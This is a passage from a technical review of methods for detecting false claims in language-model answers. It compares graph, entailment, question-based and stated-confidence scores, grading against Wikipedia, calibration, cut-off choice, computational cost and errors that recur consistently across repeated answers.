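The researchers report that all these gains are statistically significant, but their test probably overstates the certainty. They resampled the claims many times and applied a significance test to the resampled results, so the p-value depends partly on how many resamples they drew. The consistency of the gains across three models and two datasets is more convincing than the test.

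On a third dataset, Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, AUROC barely changed (−0.008 to +0.011), but AUPRC still rose by 0.027 to 0.050. Jiang and colleagues trust these results less because the automatic labels more often marked true claims as false.

Other measures of a claim's position were less successful. Betweenness centrality, which counts how many shortest paths run through a claim, had a lower AUROC than plain support in every test on FActScore and PopQA. Eigenvector centrality, which gives a claim a high score if it is linked to high-scoring answers, also had a lower AUROC in every test. Eigenvector centrality is the most direct way to reward a claim for appearing beside widely repeated ones, so its failure suggests that closeness works for some other reason. PageRank, which measures how often a random walk through the graph would visit a claim, beat plain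 support only for GPT-3.5's biographies.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the success of closeness to the fact that false claims in GPT-3.5's biographies tended to be further from other claims than true ones were. But part of this difference would exist even if closeness added nothing to a simple count of the answers containing each claim, because a claim that appears in more answers is automatically nearer to the rest. The researchers also found that closeness became more accurate when they built the graph from the claims of more answers but evaluated the same claims.

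### How much comes from breaking ties

With five answers, a claim taken from one of them normally has only five possible support scores, from 0.2 to 1. Many true and false claims therefore tie, and AUROC counts each tie as half a correct ranking. Suppose 60% of false claims and 20% of true ones appear in only one answer. Then 12% of true-false claim pairs tie at the lowest score. A second score that ranked three-quarters of these pairs correctly would raise AUROC by 0.03.

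Jiang and colleagues found a gain of about this size. Closeness raised AUROC by an average of 0.043 with five answers and 0.030 with ten, across the six combinations of model and dataset. If tie-breaking matters, the gain should be smaller with more answers, since ten answers allow more distinct support scores than five.

Ties may also explain why AUPRC improved more. False claims are concentrated at the lowest support score, which a detector flags first. Closeness ranks the claims within that group. With plain support they are tied, so a user who wants to flag only the most suspicious few has to pick them at random.

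The researchers tried a simpler way to break ties. They asked the model how likely each claim was, on a six-step scale from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)", and averaged the reply with the support score. On average, this gave nearly half the AUROC gain of closeness when five answers were used, and a quarter when ten were used. Both methods can also move a claim with low support above one with higher support, as the four invented details showed for closeness. A cleaner test would use closeness only to order claims with equal support.

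Later comparisons found much less benefit. Bouchard and colleagues tested newer models in 2026 and found that the best graph score's AUROC was within 0.01 of plain entailment's for every model and dataset. Their entailment score averages probabilities instead of counting yes-or-no verdicts, so it should produce few exact ties.

Fan and colleagues used yes-or-no links and five answers, as in the original test, so ties should have been common. Yet the average AUROC of closeness was only 0.008 higher than that of plain support on biographies, and 0.009 lower on LongFact. Breaking ties therefore does not always produce a large gain.

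The researchers scored different sets of claims, which may matter. Jiang and colleagues scored the merged list, where a claim found in all five answers counts once. Fan and colleagues scored each biography's claims separately, much as someone checking one original answer would. Suppose five answers share ten claims and each adds ten that appear in no other answer. The merged list has 60 claims, 50 of which appear in only one answer, while each answer has 20 claims, ten of which are unique to it. Merging thus increases the share of claims that tie at the lowest score, which gives closeness more opportunity to help.

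The graph also takes more computation to build. With ten repeated answers, Bouchard and colleagues needed about three times as many comparisons as for plain entailment, because the merged list of claims was about three times as long as the original answer's list. The graph also required 31 extra calls to a language model instead of 11, since the model has to split the repeated answers into claims and merge them. The small gains in the later tests hardly justify this for someone checking a single answer. The merged list is more useful for writing a new answer from the most reliable claims, which Jiang and colleagues also tested.

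### Later graph methods

*SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of graph but takes claims only from the original answer. It sorts the claims and answers into nested groups with many links inside each group and few between them, choosing the grouping that gives the shortest description of a random walk through the graph. A claim's score is the number of bits needed to locate it, and the researchers say that well-connected claims should need fewer bits.

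They tested this on 7,407 claims by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, about a quarter of which were false. AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.78 to 0.85 for discrete semantic entropy, the next-best method in their main comparison. They also report better results than with closeness, but only in a chart without exact values.

Their printed formula doesn't match this description. In the simplest case, with no nested groups, a claim's score is −p log₂ p, where p is its number of links divided by twice the number of links in the graph. In the chemist example, "Leeds" would score 0.48 bits and the medal 0.27, so "Leeds" would be rated more uncertain even though it appears in every answer. A detector that ranked claims this way could hardly reach an AUROC above 0.8, so the researchers' program probably calculates something different.

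*Zero-resource Hallucination Detection for Text Generation via Graph-based Contextual Knowledge Triples Modeling* (2024) turns the facts in each answer into triples and connects them in a graph. A neural network then passes information between neighbouring triples, so the comparison with other answers takes each fact's context into account. This could help when two answers use the same words about different people or events. Sawczyn and colleagues also call their triples a knowledge graph, but they score each triple separately, by its support in the repeated answers.

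Many other graph scores can't single out a false claim. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes several that link whole answers to one another by entailment or similarity. These measure how uncertain the model is about a question, so every claim in an answer would get the same score.

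## Testing a detector and comparing the methods

The AUROCs for claims in the earlier tests range from about 0.5 to 0.9, but the researchers used different models, prompts and labels. These choices can change an AUROC as much as the method does, so a fair comparison requires testing every method on the same claims. Bouchard and colleagues published such a comparison in February 2026, covering most of the methods described so far.

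A basic test has four steps:

1. Choose the prompts, and have the model write an original answer and several repeated answers to each.
2. Split the original answers into claims, and label each claim true or false using a source the model did not write.
3. Use the claims about some of the topics to choose a cut-off and any other settings.
4. Run the detector on the remaining topics, and report how well it ranks the claims, its precision and recall at the cut-off, and its calibration.

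The third step divides the data by topic because claims from one answer share repeated answers and often contain the same mistakes. Dividing the claims at random could put "born in Leeds" in one half and "born in Leeds in 1931" in the other, which would make the detector's test score too high.

### How base rates change precision

The choice of topics largely determines how many claims are false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked ChatGPT for biographies of people with different levels of fame. Wikipedia supported about 80% of ChatGPT's claims about the best-known people but only 16% of those about the least known.

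The share of false claims, or base rate, affects precision even if the detector stays equally good at telling true from false. Suppose a detector catches 70% of false claims and wrongly flags 20% of true ones:

| False claims per 100 | False claims flagged | True claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 58.8 | 3.2 | 95% |
| 28 | 19.6 | 14.4 | 58% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 19.0 | 16% |

The first row matches the rate of false claims in what ChatGPT wrote about the least-known people, and the second is close to the rate in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies. A yes-or-no detector with these rates has an AUROC of 0.75 in every row, so AUROC alone does not show that five out of six flags in the last row are false alarms. For most flags to be right when five claims in 100 are false, the detector would have to flag fewer than 4% of the true ones.

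Base rates also differ between subjects. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on 600 answers from four small open models, and the share of hallucinated answers varied 37-fold across three domains. A single precision figure for all three would be misleading. Three of the six detectors, including one based on semantic entropy, gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. Comparing five repeated answers ranked them in the right direction, but the AUROC was only 0.638. A few labelled examples from the model in question would reveal a reversed ranking before anyone relied on it.

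### Grading claims against Wikipedia

FActScore is the share of an answer's claims that a chosen source supports. To measure it by hand, Min and colleagues picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages, balanced by fame and nationality, and asked three systems for a biography of each. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split the biographies into claims, and people corrected the list. Other annotators then marked each claim as supported by Wikipedia, unsupported or irrelevant. This cost about $4 per biography. When two annotators labelled the same claims, they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the system.

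The automatic version retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, puts them in a prompt with the claim, and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false. Some variants also require the claim to pass a second check, which hides each token of the claim in turn and measures how well a model that draws on Wikipedia can predict it.

The reported error rate of below 2% is for a system's average score. An average can be right even when many individual labels are wrong, because ten true claims marked false cancel out ten false claims marked true. For ChatGPT's biographies, a small LLaMA model with both checks came within 0.4 percentage points of the human average, while ChatGPT as grader was off by 6.8 points. But ChatGPT was better at labelling individual claims, with an F1 of 80.2 for finding unsupported claims, compared with 70.5 for the LLaMA version. F1 is 2PR/(P +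 R), where P is precision and R is recall, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Testing a claim-level detector requires good individual labels, so F1 matters more here than the error in the average.

ChatGPT erred mostly by accepting unsupported claims. Min and colleagues examined 30 of its errors. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence about the claim, and in another 17%, other passages had distracted the model. Bouchard and colleagues avoided the retrieval problem by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the whole article. They told it to answer yes only if the text directly supported the claim, and no if the claim contradicted the text or went beyond it.

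These instructions label a true claim as false whenever the article omits it. To find out how common this is, Min and colleagues took 30 of ChatGPT's claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support and checked them against the wider web. Three were true, including one about a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere, which Google Books lists but her Wikipedia article did not mention. With only 30 claims, the real rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 27%.

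*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the score: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim is equally important, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies mostly meet the first and third. As an exception, two annotators disagreed about whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor, because he patented a metal detector but Alexander Graham Bell had built one about 50 years earlier. Under the second assumption, a wrong cause of death counts no more than a wrong middle name.

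### How grading errors affect a test

When GPT-4o checked a sample of Gemini's grades, the two models disagreed on 8% to 11% of the claims. One of them was wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate on that sample was at least 4% to 6%. It may be higher, since both could make the same mistake. Agreement was about as high when Gemini graded its own answers as when it graded another model's, which suggests that it did not favour its own answers much.

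Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that the effect of these errors depends on whether they are related to the detector's scores. Unrelated errors pull every AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. For example, suppose 28 of 100 claims are false, a detector's real AUROC is 0.80, and the grader mislabels a random 10% of both the true and the false claims. The measured AUROC would be about 0.72. If only 5 claims were false, it would be about 0.59, because two-thirds of the claims labelled false would really be true. Testing a detector on a more accurate model therefore requires a more accurate grader.

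Related errors are worse because they can change which method ranks first. The clearest examples come from tests that grade short answers by word overlap. ROUGE-L, a common measure, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, then calculates an F1 score from the fraction of each text that the sequence covers. Many researchers count an answer as correct if this score is above a fixed threshold, such as 0.3. At that threshold, the correct answer "The capital of France is Paris" counts as wrong because it scores 0.29 against the reference "Paris", while the incorrect answer "3 May 1934" counts as right because it scores 0.67 against the reference "3 May 1931".

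Long correct answers thus tend to count as errors, so any detector that gives long answers high uncertainty will look better than it is. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured this effect with two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, by comparing ROUGE labels with labels from GPT-4o mini, which matched human judgements much better. For Mistral's answers to real Google searches, the AUROC of a detector based on token probabilities dropped from 0.852 with the ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the GPT-4o mini labels. The AUROC of semantic entropy was more stable. Averaged over three sets of questions, it fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama.

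The researchers also tried the average length of ten answers as a detector. When GPT-4o mini labeled the answers and the prompt included example questions, length had an average AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues tested eight methods on four models and four datasets. The length of a single answer did well with word-overlap labels but came last when a language model graded the answers. The two studies' results may differ because of the models and prompts, or because the first study averaged length over repeated answers. Either way, length is a good baseline because measuring it takes almost no computation.

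Another check is to compare detectors only among texts of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this with four length bands and gives the base rate for each. The better of its two detectors outperformed the other in all four bands, so its advantage did not come from separating long texts from short ones.

Using a language model as the grader removes most of the length problem. But if the same model also runs the detector, its mistakes may affect both the labels and the detector's output, making the detector look more accurate than it is. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found this kind of bias in question answering with retrieved documents, where detectors that use language models scored too high when the labels also came from language models. Bouchard and colleagues partly avoided this by using a small, separate NLI model to compare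 claims with repeated answers.

Repeated answers and Wikipedia may share a different bias, since both tend to leave out minor details. Suppose a model correctly mentions a little-known memoir in only one answer out of ten, and the person's Wikipedia article omits it. The claim gets a low support score and the grader labels it false, so the test counts a false alarm as a success. Nobody has measured how much this inflates the AUROC of support scores. One could estimate it by taking a sample of low-scoring claims that the grader rejected and checking them against more sources.

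### Ranking claims within one answer

Most tests pool the claims from all the answers before calculating AUROC. A detector can then score well by identifying topics the model often gets wrong, even if it can't tell which claims within an answer are false. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) therefore reports two values, one for the pooled data and one that only compares parts of the same answer.

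The difference can be large. Suppose a biography of a famous person has 2 false claims out of 20, and one of an obscure person has 14 out of 20. Suppose also that a detector gives every claim in the first a score of 0.9 and every claim in the second a score of 0.3. Its AUROC within each biography is 0.5, no better than chance, but its pooled AUROC is 0.81.

Someone checking a single biography needs the detector to rank the claims within it. Bouchard and colleagues do not report ranking within answers separately, but they report how well an answer's average score predicts its accuracy. For biographies, the correlation between the average entailment score and the share of correct claims was between 0.56 and 0.73. Some of the detector's success on biographies may therefore come from identifying people the model knows little about. For Llama 4 Maverick's answers on science and geography, the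 correlation was only 0.09, but the AUROC for claims was 0.67. Most of that ranking ability probably comes from differences between claims in the same answer.

### Comparing the methods on the same claims

Bouchard and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 500 biographies and 400 topics from science and geography, with ten answers to each prompt. The topics were 100 each of mountains, chemical elements, human nerves and scientific laws. The researchers picked the topics with the longest Wikipedia articles, which makes grading easier but leaves out obscure topics, where models are more likely to invent things.

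The next table gives the AUROC for each model and set of prompts. The graph and question columns show the best of several versions, and the last column shows the best sentence score that uses either repeated answers or questions.

| Prompts and model | Claims: entailment | Claims: graph | Claims: questions | Claims: stated confidence | Sentences: best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
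| Biographies, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Biographies, GPT-4o mini | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Biographies, GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Biographies, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Science and geography, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Science and geography, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
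| Science and geography, GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Science and geography, GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Science and geography, Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

The best claim-level AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the model and prompts, while no sentence-level method scored above 0.716. Plain entailment was the best method or within 0.01 of the best in all ten rows. The graph scores were sometimes the best, but never by enough to matter in practice. The best version of the graph score also varied from row to row, so a user who had to choose one in advance would gain even less.

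For most models, all the claim-level methods had a lower AUROC on science and geography than on biographies, and entailment's fell by up to 0.12. The four subjects gave similar results, so no single subject explains the drop. The share of false claims was about the same as for biographies. The drop is possibly because errors about well-documented subjects are more often consistent across repeated answers, but the researchers did not test this.

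Entailment also had the highest AUPRC in every row. Here AUPRC treats true claims as the class to find, so its chance level is the share of claims that are true. For biographies, the detector's AUPRC was higher for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o mini (0.90 against 0.85), but so was chance (0.79 against 0.65). The detector therefore covered slightly more of the distance from chance to a perfect score for GPT-4o mini.

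Question-based scores came last or near last for claims, partly because a claim such as "Katherine Ryan was an actor" leads to questions with several right answers. The researchers also tried alternatives to semantic entropy for comparing the answers. Checking the answers for contradictions usually worked best, since "comedian" and "writer" need not count as a contradiction, but it raised AUROC by only about 0.01 to 0.04.

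The same contradiction check ranked individual claims only slightly better than chance, but it was much better at judging whole answers on science and geography. Its average score correlated with an answer's accuracy at 0.37 to 0.61, compared with 0.09 to 0.50 for entailment. It could therefore help identify unreliable answers on these subjects.

### The model's stated confidence

A much simpler method, which requires no repeated answers, is to ask the model how likely a claim is to be true. Bouchard and colleagues gave the model the original question and the claim, and had it reply on the same six-step scale that Jiang and colleagues used, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The method's AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.69, which was below entailment in every row of the table but above the best question-based score in seven of the ten rows.

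With only six possible replies, many claims get the same score. If a model rates nearly all its claims "almost certain", the scores barely distinguish between them. A reply may also reflect how plausible a claim is to the model rather than how reliably the model recalls the fact, whereas repeated answers require it to produce the fact again.

### Calibration

A score can rank claims well without being a good estimate of the probability that they are true. The usual measure of how good the estimates are is the expected calibration error (ECE). Claims with similar scores are grouped, and the ECE is the average absolute difference between each group's average score and the share of its claims that are true, weighted by group size. Suppose 60 claims have an average score of 0.9 and 80% are true, while 40 claims have an average score of 0.3 and 50% are true. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2, or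 0.14.

Bouchard and colleagues found an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15 for entailment on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on science and geography. The ECE for stated confidence varied more, from 0.06 to 0.28 across all ten combinations. Three of the graph scores, including PageRank, had ECEs of around 0.6 to 0.8. PageRank scores are not meant to be probabilities; they divide a total of 1 among all the claims and answers in the graph, so even a well-supported claim gets a score near zero.

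A detector can have a low ECE and still fail to separate true claims from false ones. If 72% of claims are true, giving every claim a score of 0.72 produces an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. For sentences, the method that asked new questions and counted exact matches between the answers was the best calibrated in eight of ten cases, but its AUROC never exceeded 0.64.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a claim's score and its label (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and the ability to separate true claims from false ones. Giving every claim the same score, equal to the share p of true claims, yields a baseline Brier score of p(1 − p). For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, this baseline is 0.20, and entailment did slightly better at 0.18. For GPT-4o's biographies, entailment got 0.19, worse than the baseline of 0.16. On science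 and geography, entailment got 0.22 to 0.24, no better than the baseline for any of the five models. Developers should therefore not show users a support score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that a claim is true unless the scores have first been calibrated on labelled claims.

The adjustment can harm the ranking. Amit and colleagues compared several ways of converting raw confidence into probabilities. Grouping similar scores and replacing each with the share of correct cases in its group gave the lowest ECE, but it also lowered AUROC, partly because all scores in a group then tie. A tool can avoid this by ranking by the raw scores and using the adjusted ones only for display.

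### Choosing a cut-off

To see whether a cut-off works on new topics, Bouchard and colleagues divided Llama 4 Maverick's claims in half, chose the cut-off with the best F1 on one half and tested it on the other. F1 measures how well the detector finds true claims, on a scale of 0 to 1. On biographies, entailment scored 0.840 with a cut-off from other biographies and 0.812 with one from science and geography. On science and geography, it scored 0.844 with a cut-off from those subjects and 0.829 with one from biographies. The researchers conclude that cut-offs transfer well between subjects.

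The results look less impressive next to a detector that accepts every claim. Such a detector has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, the share of claims that are true, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). This is 0.814 for the biographies and 0.847 for science and geography. The cut-off chosen on science and geography did no better than this on biographies, or even on science and geography. The question-based method's F1 scores on biographies, 0.814 and 0.815, are also what accepting every claim gives, so their closeness doesn't show that the method transfers well between subjects.

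Min and colleagues provide a similar comparison for finding unsupported claims. They used a small LLaMA model to compare each of ChatGPT's claims with repeated answers and took a majority vote. The F1 was 48.4 out of 100, while flagging every claim would have scored 58.3. An F1 means little without the scores for flagging everything and flagging nothing. A majority vote is only one possible cut-off, though, so the underlying scores may still have ranked the claims usefully.

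A cut-off chosen for one method can fail badly on another because their scores are distributed differently. When Bouchard and colleagues applied a cut-off from a question-based sentence score to sentence entailment on biographies, F1 fell from 0.625 to 0.403. Anyone who changes the method should choose a new cut-off on labelled data, and the same probably applies to changing the NLI model behind it.

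### What each method costs

The methods also differ in how much computation they need. The following table assumes an original answer with 5 sentences and 25 claims, and ten repeated answers, using round numbers based on the averages in Bouchard and colleagues. For the question-based methods, it also assumes one question per claim or two per sentence, with six answers to each question. Comparisons are runs of the NLI model, and model calls are requests to a language model beyond the one that produced the original answer.

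| Method | Comparisons | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claims: entailment | 250 | 11 |
| Claims: graph | 750 | 31 |
| Claims: questions | 125 | 176 |
| Claims: stated confidence | 0 | 26 |
| Sentences: entailment | 50 | 10 |
| Sentences: closest sentence in each repeated answer | 250 | 10 |
| Sentences: questions | 50 | 65 |

The 11 calls for claim entailment are ten to generate the repeated answers and one to split the original answer into claims. Asking questions takes seven calls for each of the 25 claims, one to write the question and six to answer it, plus one call to extract the claims. The 125 comparisons come from the researchers' formula, though they list about 250 elsewhere in the paper. Stated confidence takes one call per claim, plus one to extract the claims.

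Counting calls exaggerates the difference between some methods because each repeated biography is about 90 words long, while the answer to a question may be a single name. The comparisons take relatively little compute because the NLI model is small. On an Nvidia T4, an older graphics card, all the comparisons for one model and one set of prompts took about half an hour for sentence entailment, 2.5 hours for claim entailment and 7.5 hours for the graph.

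The researchers left out the method of splitting every repeated answer into claims and comparing each original claim with all of them, because it would take 10 × 25 × 25, or 6,250, comparisons per answer. They recommend claim entailment as the default. Using five repeated answers instead of ten halves its comparisons to 125 and reduces the calls to six. If splitting the text into claims takes too much computation, they suggest sentence entailment.

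### Results on newer models

None of the five models in this comparison is still among the strongest. Fan and colleagues' paper came out in April 2026, but they also worked mainly with models from 2024 and early 2025. Zhao and colleagues have more recent results for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, and comparing repeated answers still worked well on those models' claims.

Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on long answers that a program can grade exactly. The tasks included multiplying matrices, predicting the output of code and replacing each letter in a DNA sequence with its partner. Exact grading removes grading errors, but the confidence scores came from token probabilities or the model's stated confidence, not from repeated answers. Within a single answer, the AUROC for individual elements, such as one number in a matrix, was between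 0.45 and 0.7 for many models. Token probabilities worked better than stated confidence.

Scoring whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, gave a higher pooled AUROC than scoring single elements. The reverse was true in the biographies, where scoring claims worked better than scoring sentences, so the smallest unit isn't always the easiest to judge. A line of numbers contains many similar parts, and combining their token probabilities may average out some of the noise, whereas the claims in a sentence can be about different things.

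Amit and colleagues also compared models of the same design and size with and without reasoning. Reasoning increased the share of correct elements by 78% in relative terms but reduced AUROC by 23%. Calibration improved too, though they attributed this to the higher accuracy, based on a statistical analysis. Their result agrees with Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes the remaining errors harder to detect, even though the two groups measured confidence differently.

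More accurate models also leave fewer errors to test a detector on. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.919 for GPT-5's stated confidence on 108 medical multiple-choice trials. GPT-5 got 94.4% of them right, so the figure depends on only six wrong answers. GPT-5.5 did so well that the researchers could not estimate its AUROC and called for a harder test. The same problem will affect biographies. Collecting 300 false claims takes about 43 biographies of 25 claims each if 28% of the claims are false, but 240 biographies if 5% are.

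## Errors the methods miss and true claims they flag

Comparing repeated answers measures how much a model's output varies, so it can miss false claims that the model repeats consistently and flag true claims that change from one answer to the next.

### How a false claim can recur in every answer

Some consistent errors are misconceptions that the training text repeats, and a model that imitates that text more closely also imitates its mistakes. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites the 2022 TruthfulQA paper, which found that larger models scored lower on the benchmark because they imitated human misconceptions.

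Models can also repeat obscure falsehoods. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) suggests that they memorise errors from sparse or noisy examples. If the only web page about a chemist gives the wrong birthday, a model may learn that date and repeat it every time.

Repeated answers can also share a mistaken premise. Suppose a user asks why the chemist moved from Leeds to Paris, when she never lived in Paris. If the model does not correct the premise, every answer will place her there, though the reasons for the move may differ. A detector would then flag the reasons but not the move. The model can also introduce a false premise without the user, as when most of the biographies in the IUQ example called Rory Byrne an architect.

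A model may repeat a falsehood even when it has the right answer available. Chakrabarti writes that Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues showed in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) that models sometimes make false statements with high certainty on questions they can answer correctly. One possible cause is the wording of the prompt. If a phrase leads the model to the wrong answer, drawing more answers to the same prompt won't help, because the phrase is there every time.

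### Counting consistent errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted these errors on science and trivia questions. They tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered each question once at temperature 0 and 15 more times at temperature 0.5. A wrong first answer counted as a consistent error if all 16 answers entailed one another. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

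The number of consistent errors counted depends on the sampling settings. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives a wrong date with probability 0.9 and the right one with probability 0.1. The chance that 15 draws all give the wrong date is about 21%. If the dates differ in a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of the wrong date to 0.988, and the chance that all 15 draws give it rises to 83%. Tan and colleagues would therefore have counted fewer consistent errors at temperature 1. They used the same settings for every model, so the settings don't explain the difference between small and large models.

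They also tested semantic entropy on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for telling inconsistent errors from correct answers, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent errors. The low figures follow almost entirely from the definition, because discrete semantic entropy is zero, its lowest possible value, for every consistent error. A consistent error can therefore tie with a correct answer but never score higher, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. For the few results slightly above 0.5, the entropy was probably computed from separately sampled answers or included token probabilities.

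Liew and colleagues used a looser criterion. They drew five answers to each question at temperature 1 and kept the questions whose answers were highly consistent, whether right or wrong. Across two Llama models and three sets of questions, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.64 on these questions, compared with 0.66 on all questions. It therefore keeps some ability to rank answers even when the answers to each question nearly all agree. These figures are less certain because the researchers labelled answers by their BERTScore similarity to a reference, which can be high even when a date is wrong.

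### When all the answers fall into one group

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini on seven sets of tasks, usually with ten answers at temperature 1. When a model hallucinated, all its answers fell into one group, making semantic entropy zero, in 39% of cases on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and in 99% on a set of financial summaries.

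The 99% figure depends on what the researchers counted as the same meaning. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's content, and grouped answers whose embeddings were similar enough, without testing for entailment. The threshold for cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was between 0.80 and 0.95 depending on the task, and 0.90 for financial summaries. Two summaries of the same document that differ in one revenue figure could easily pass that threshold, even though they contradict each other.

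A language model wrote the source texts, which were about 500 words long and deliberately full of similar company names and figures. The researchers also judged whole summaries instead of individual claims. GPT-4.1 checked each summary twice, and the researchers counted it as hallucinated if either check found an unsupported claim. A summary could count as hallucinated just for dropping a qualification such as "subject to regulatory approval". Ten summaries could therefore each contain a different mistake and still form one group. The result doesn't mean that 99% of the false claims appeared in every summary, and a detector that compared individual claims might have found conflicts between them.

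Results for von Neumann entropy in the same tests suggest that the grouping did hide useful differences. This measure uses the degrees of similarity between answers directly, without sorting them into groups. For GPT-5.4's financial summaries, its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.49 for ordinary semantic entropy. When the same model read amounts from handwritten cheques, the figures were 0.77 and 0.50. Changing one digit in an amount barely changes the embedding, so answers with different amounts could end up in the same group. However, von Neumann entropy did no better than chance on GPT-4.1-mini's summaries.

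The 39% for AmbigQA is closer to a rate of consistent errors, since the answers are shorter and the threshold was stricter, at 0.95. Even so, an embedding threshold could merge answers that name different years. Token probabilities help with only some of these cases. Depending on the task, 21% to 56% of the hallucinations whose answers formed one group had lower token uncertainty than the median correct case whose answers also formed one group, compared with about 50% for a useless measure.

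### Errors that follow earlier errors

In a long answer, one false claim can lead to others. Chakrabarti had Qwen3 models answer open-ended questions on 401 topics. Claude, a model from Anthropic, then split the answers into claims and checked each one with a web search. Chakrabarti calls the unsupported claims fabrications.

The first two columns of figures in the table show how often a claim was false after a true claim and after a false one, in answers that contained both true and false claims. The next two show the average semantic entropy of the first fabrication and of fabrications directly following another. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows the following fabrications as a share of both kinds of fabrication.

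| Model size (parameters) | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Entropy, first fabrication | Entropy, following fabrications | Share that followed another |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 0.365 | 0.264 | 86% |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 0.296 | 0.204 | 79% |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 0.306 | 0.203 | 75% |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 0.255 | 0.167 | 69% |

Larger models made fewer errors, but their risk of making a false claim rose by a larger factor after an earlier false claim, from 1.08 for the smallest model to 1.71 for the largest in the table. Part of this pattern may arise because neighbouring claims often overlap, rather than because one error causes the next. For example, a wrong mission for an astronaut can make two claims in a row false. A model may also have learned less about one part of a topic than another. Including only answers with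 both true and false claims removes topics the model learned nothing about, but not these local differences.

Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for following fabrications than for first ones. There were 10,900 following fabrications and 2,858 first ones, so Chakrabarti concludes that the method works worse on the more common kind of error. These numbers alone don't establish that conclusion.

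The first reason is the way Chakrabarti calculated the entropy. An NLI model compared each claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt and classified each answer as entailing the claim, contradicting it or neutral. The entropy measures how the answers are spread over these three relations. It is zero if all 25 answers contain the claim, but also if none of them mentions it, because all 25 are then neutral.

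An invented medal that no other answer mentions would therefore look as safe as a birthplace that every answer gives. A support score would be 0 for the medal and 1 for the birthplace. The averages in the table are low enough for this to matter. If 24 of the 25 answers have the same relation to a claim and one differs, the entropy is 0.168, almost exactly the average for following fabrications by the 8-billion-parameter model.

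A detail that elaborates on an earlier fabrication is probably less likely to appear in other answers. That would lower its entropy in this test but also its support score, so a support score might catch these later fabrications more easily than the first ones. Chakrabarti does not report support scores for these claims.

The other reason is that the comparison includes only false claims. A detector's accuracy depends on how the scores of false claims differ from those of true claims. If true claims later in an answer also have lower entropy, the detector may rank those later claims just as well. Chakrabarti acknowledges that detectors still need to be compared directly on these claims.

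### The argument from a better model

Chakrabarti also gives a theoretical reason why repeated answers should miss some errors. It compares the model's probability for a token x, written p_M(x), with the probability p_O(x) from a stronger reference model:

δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x).

A positive δ means that the model gives the token a higher probability than the stronger model does. If one draws tokens from the model, the average of δ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average of δ² then has two parts:

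E[δ²] = KL² + Var(δ).

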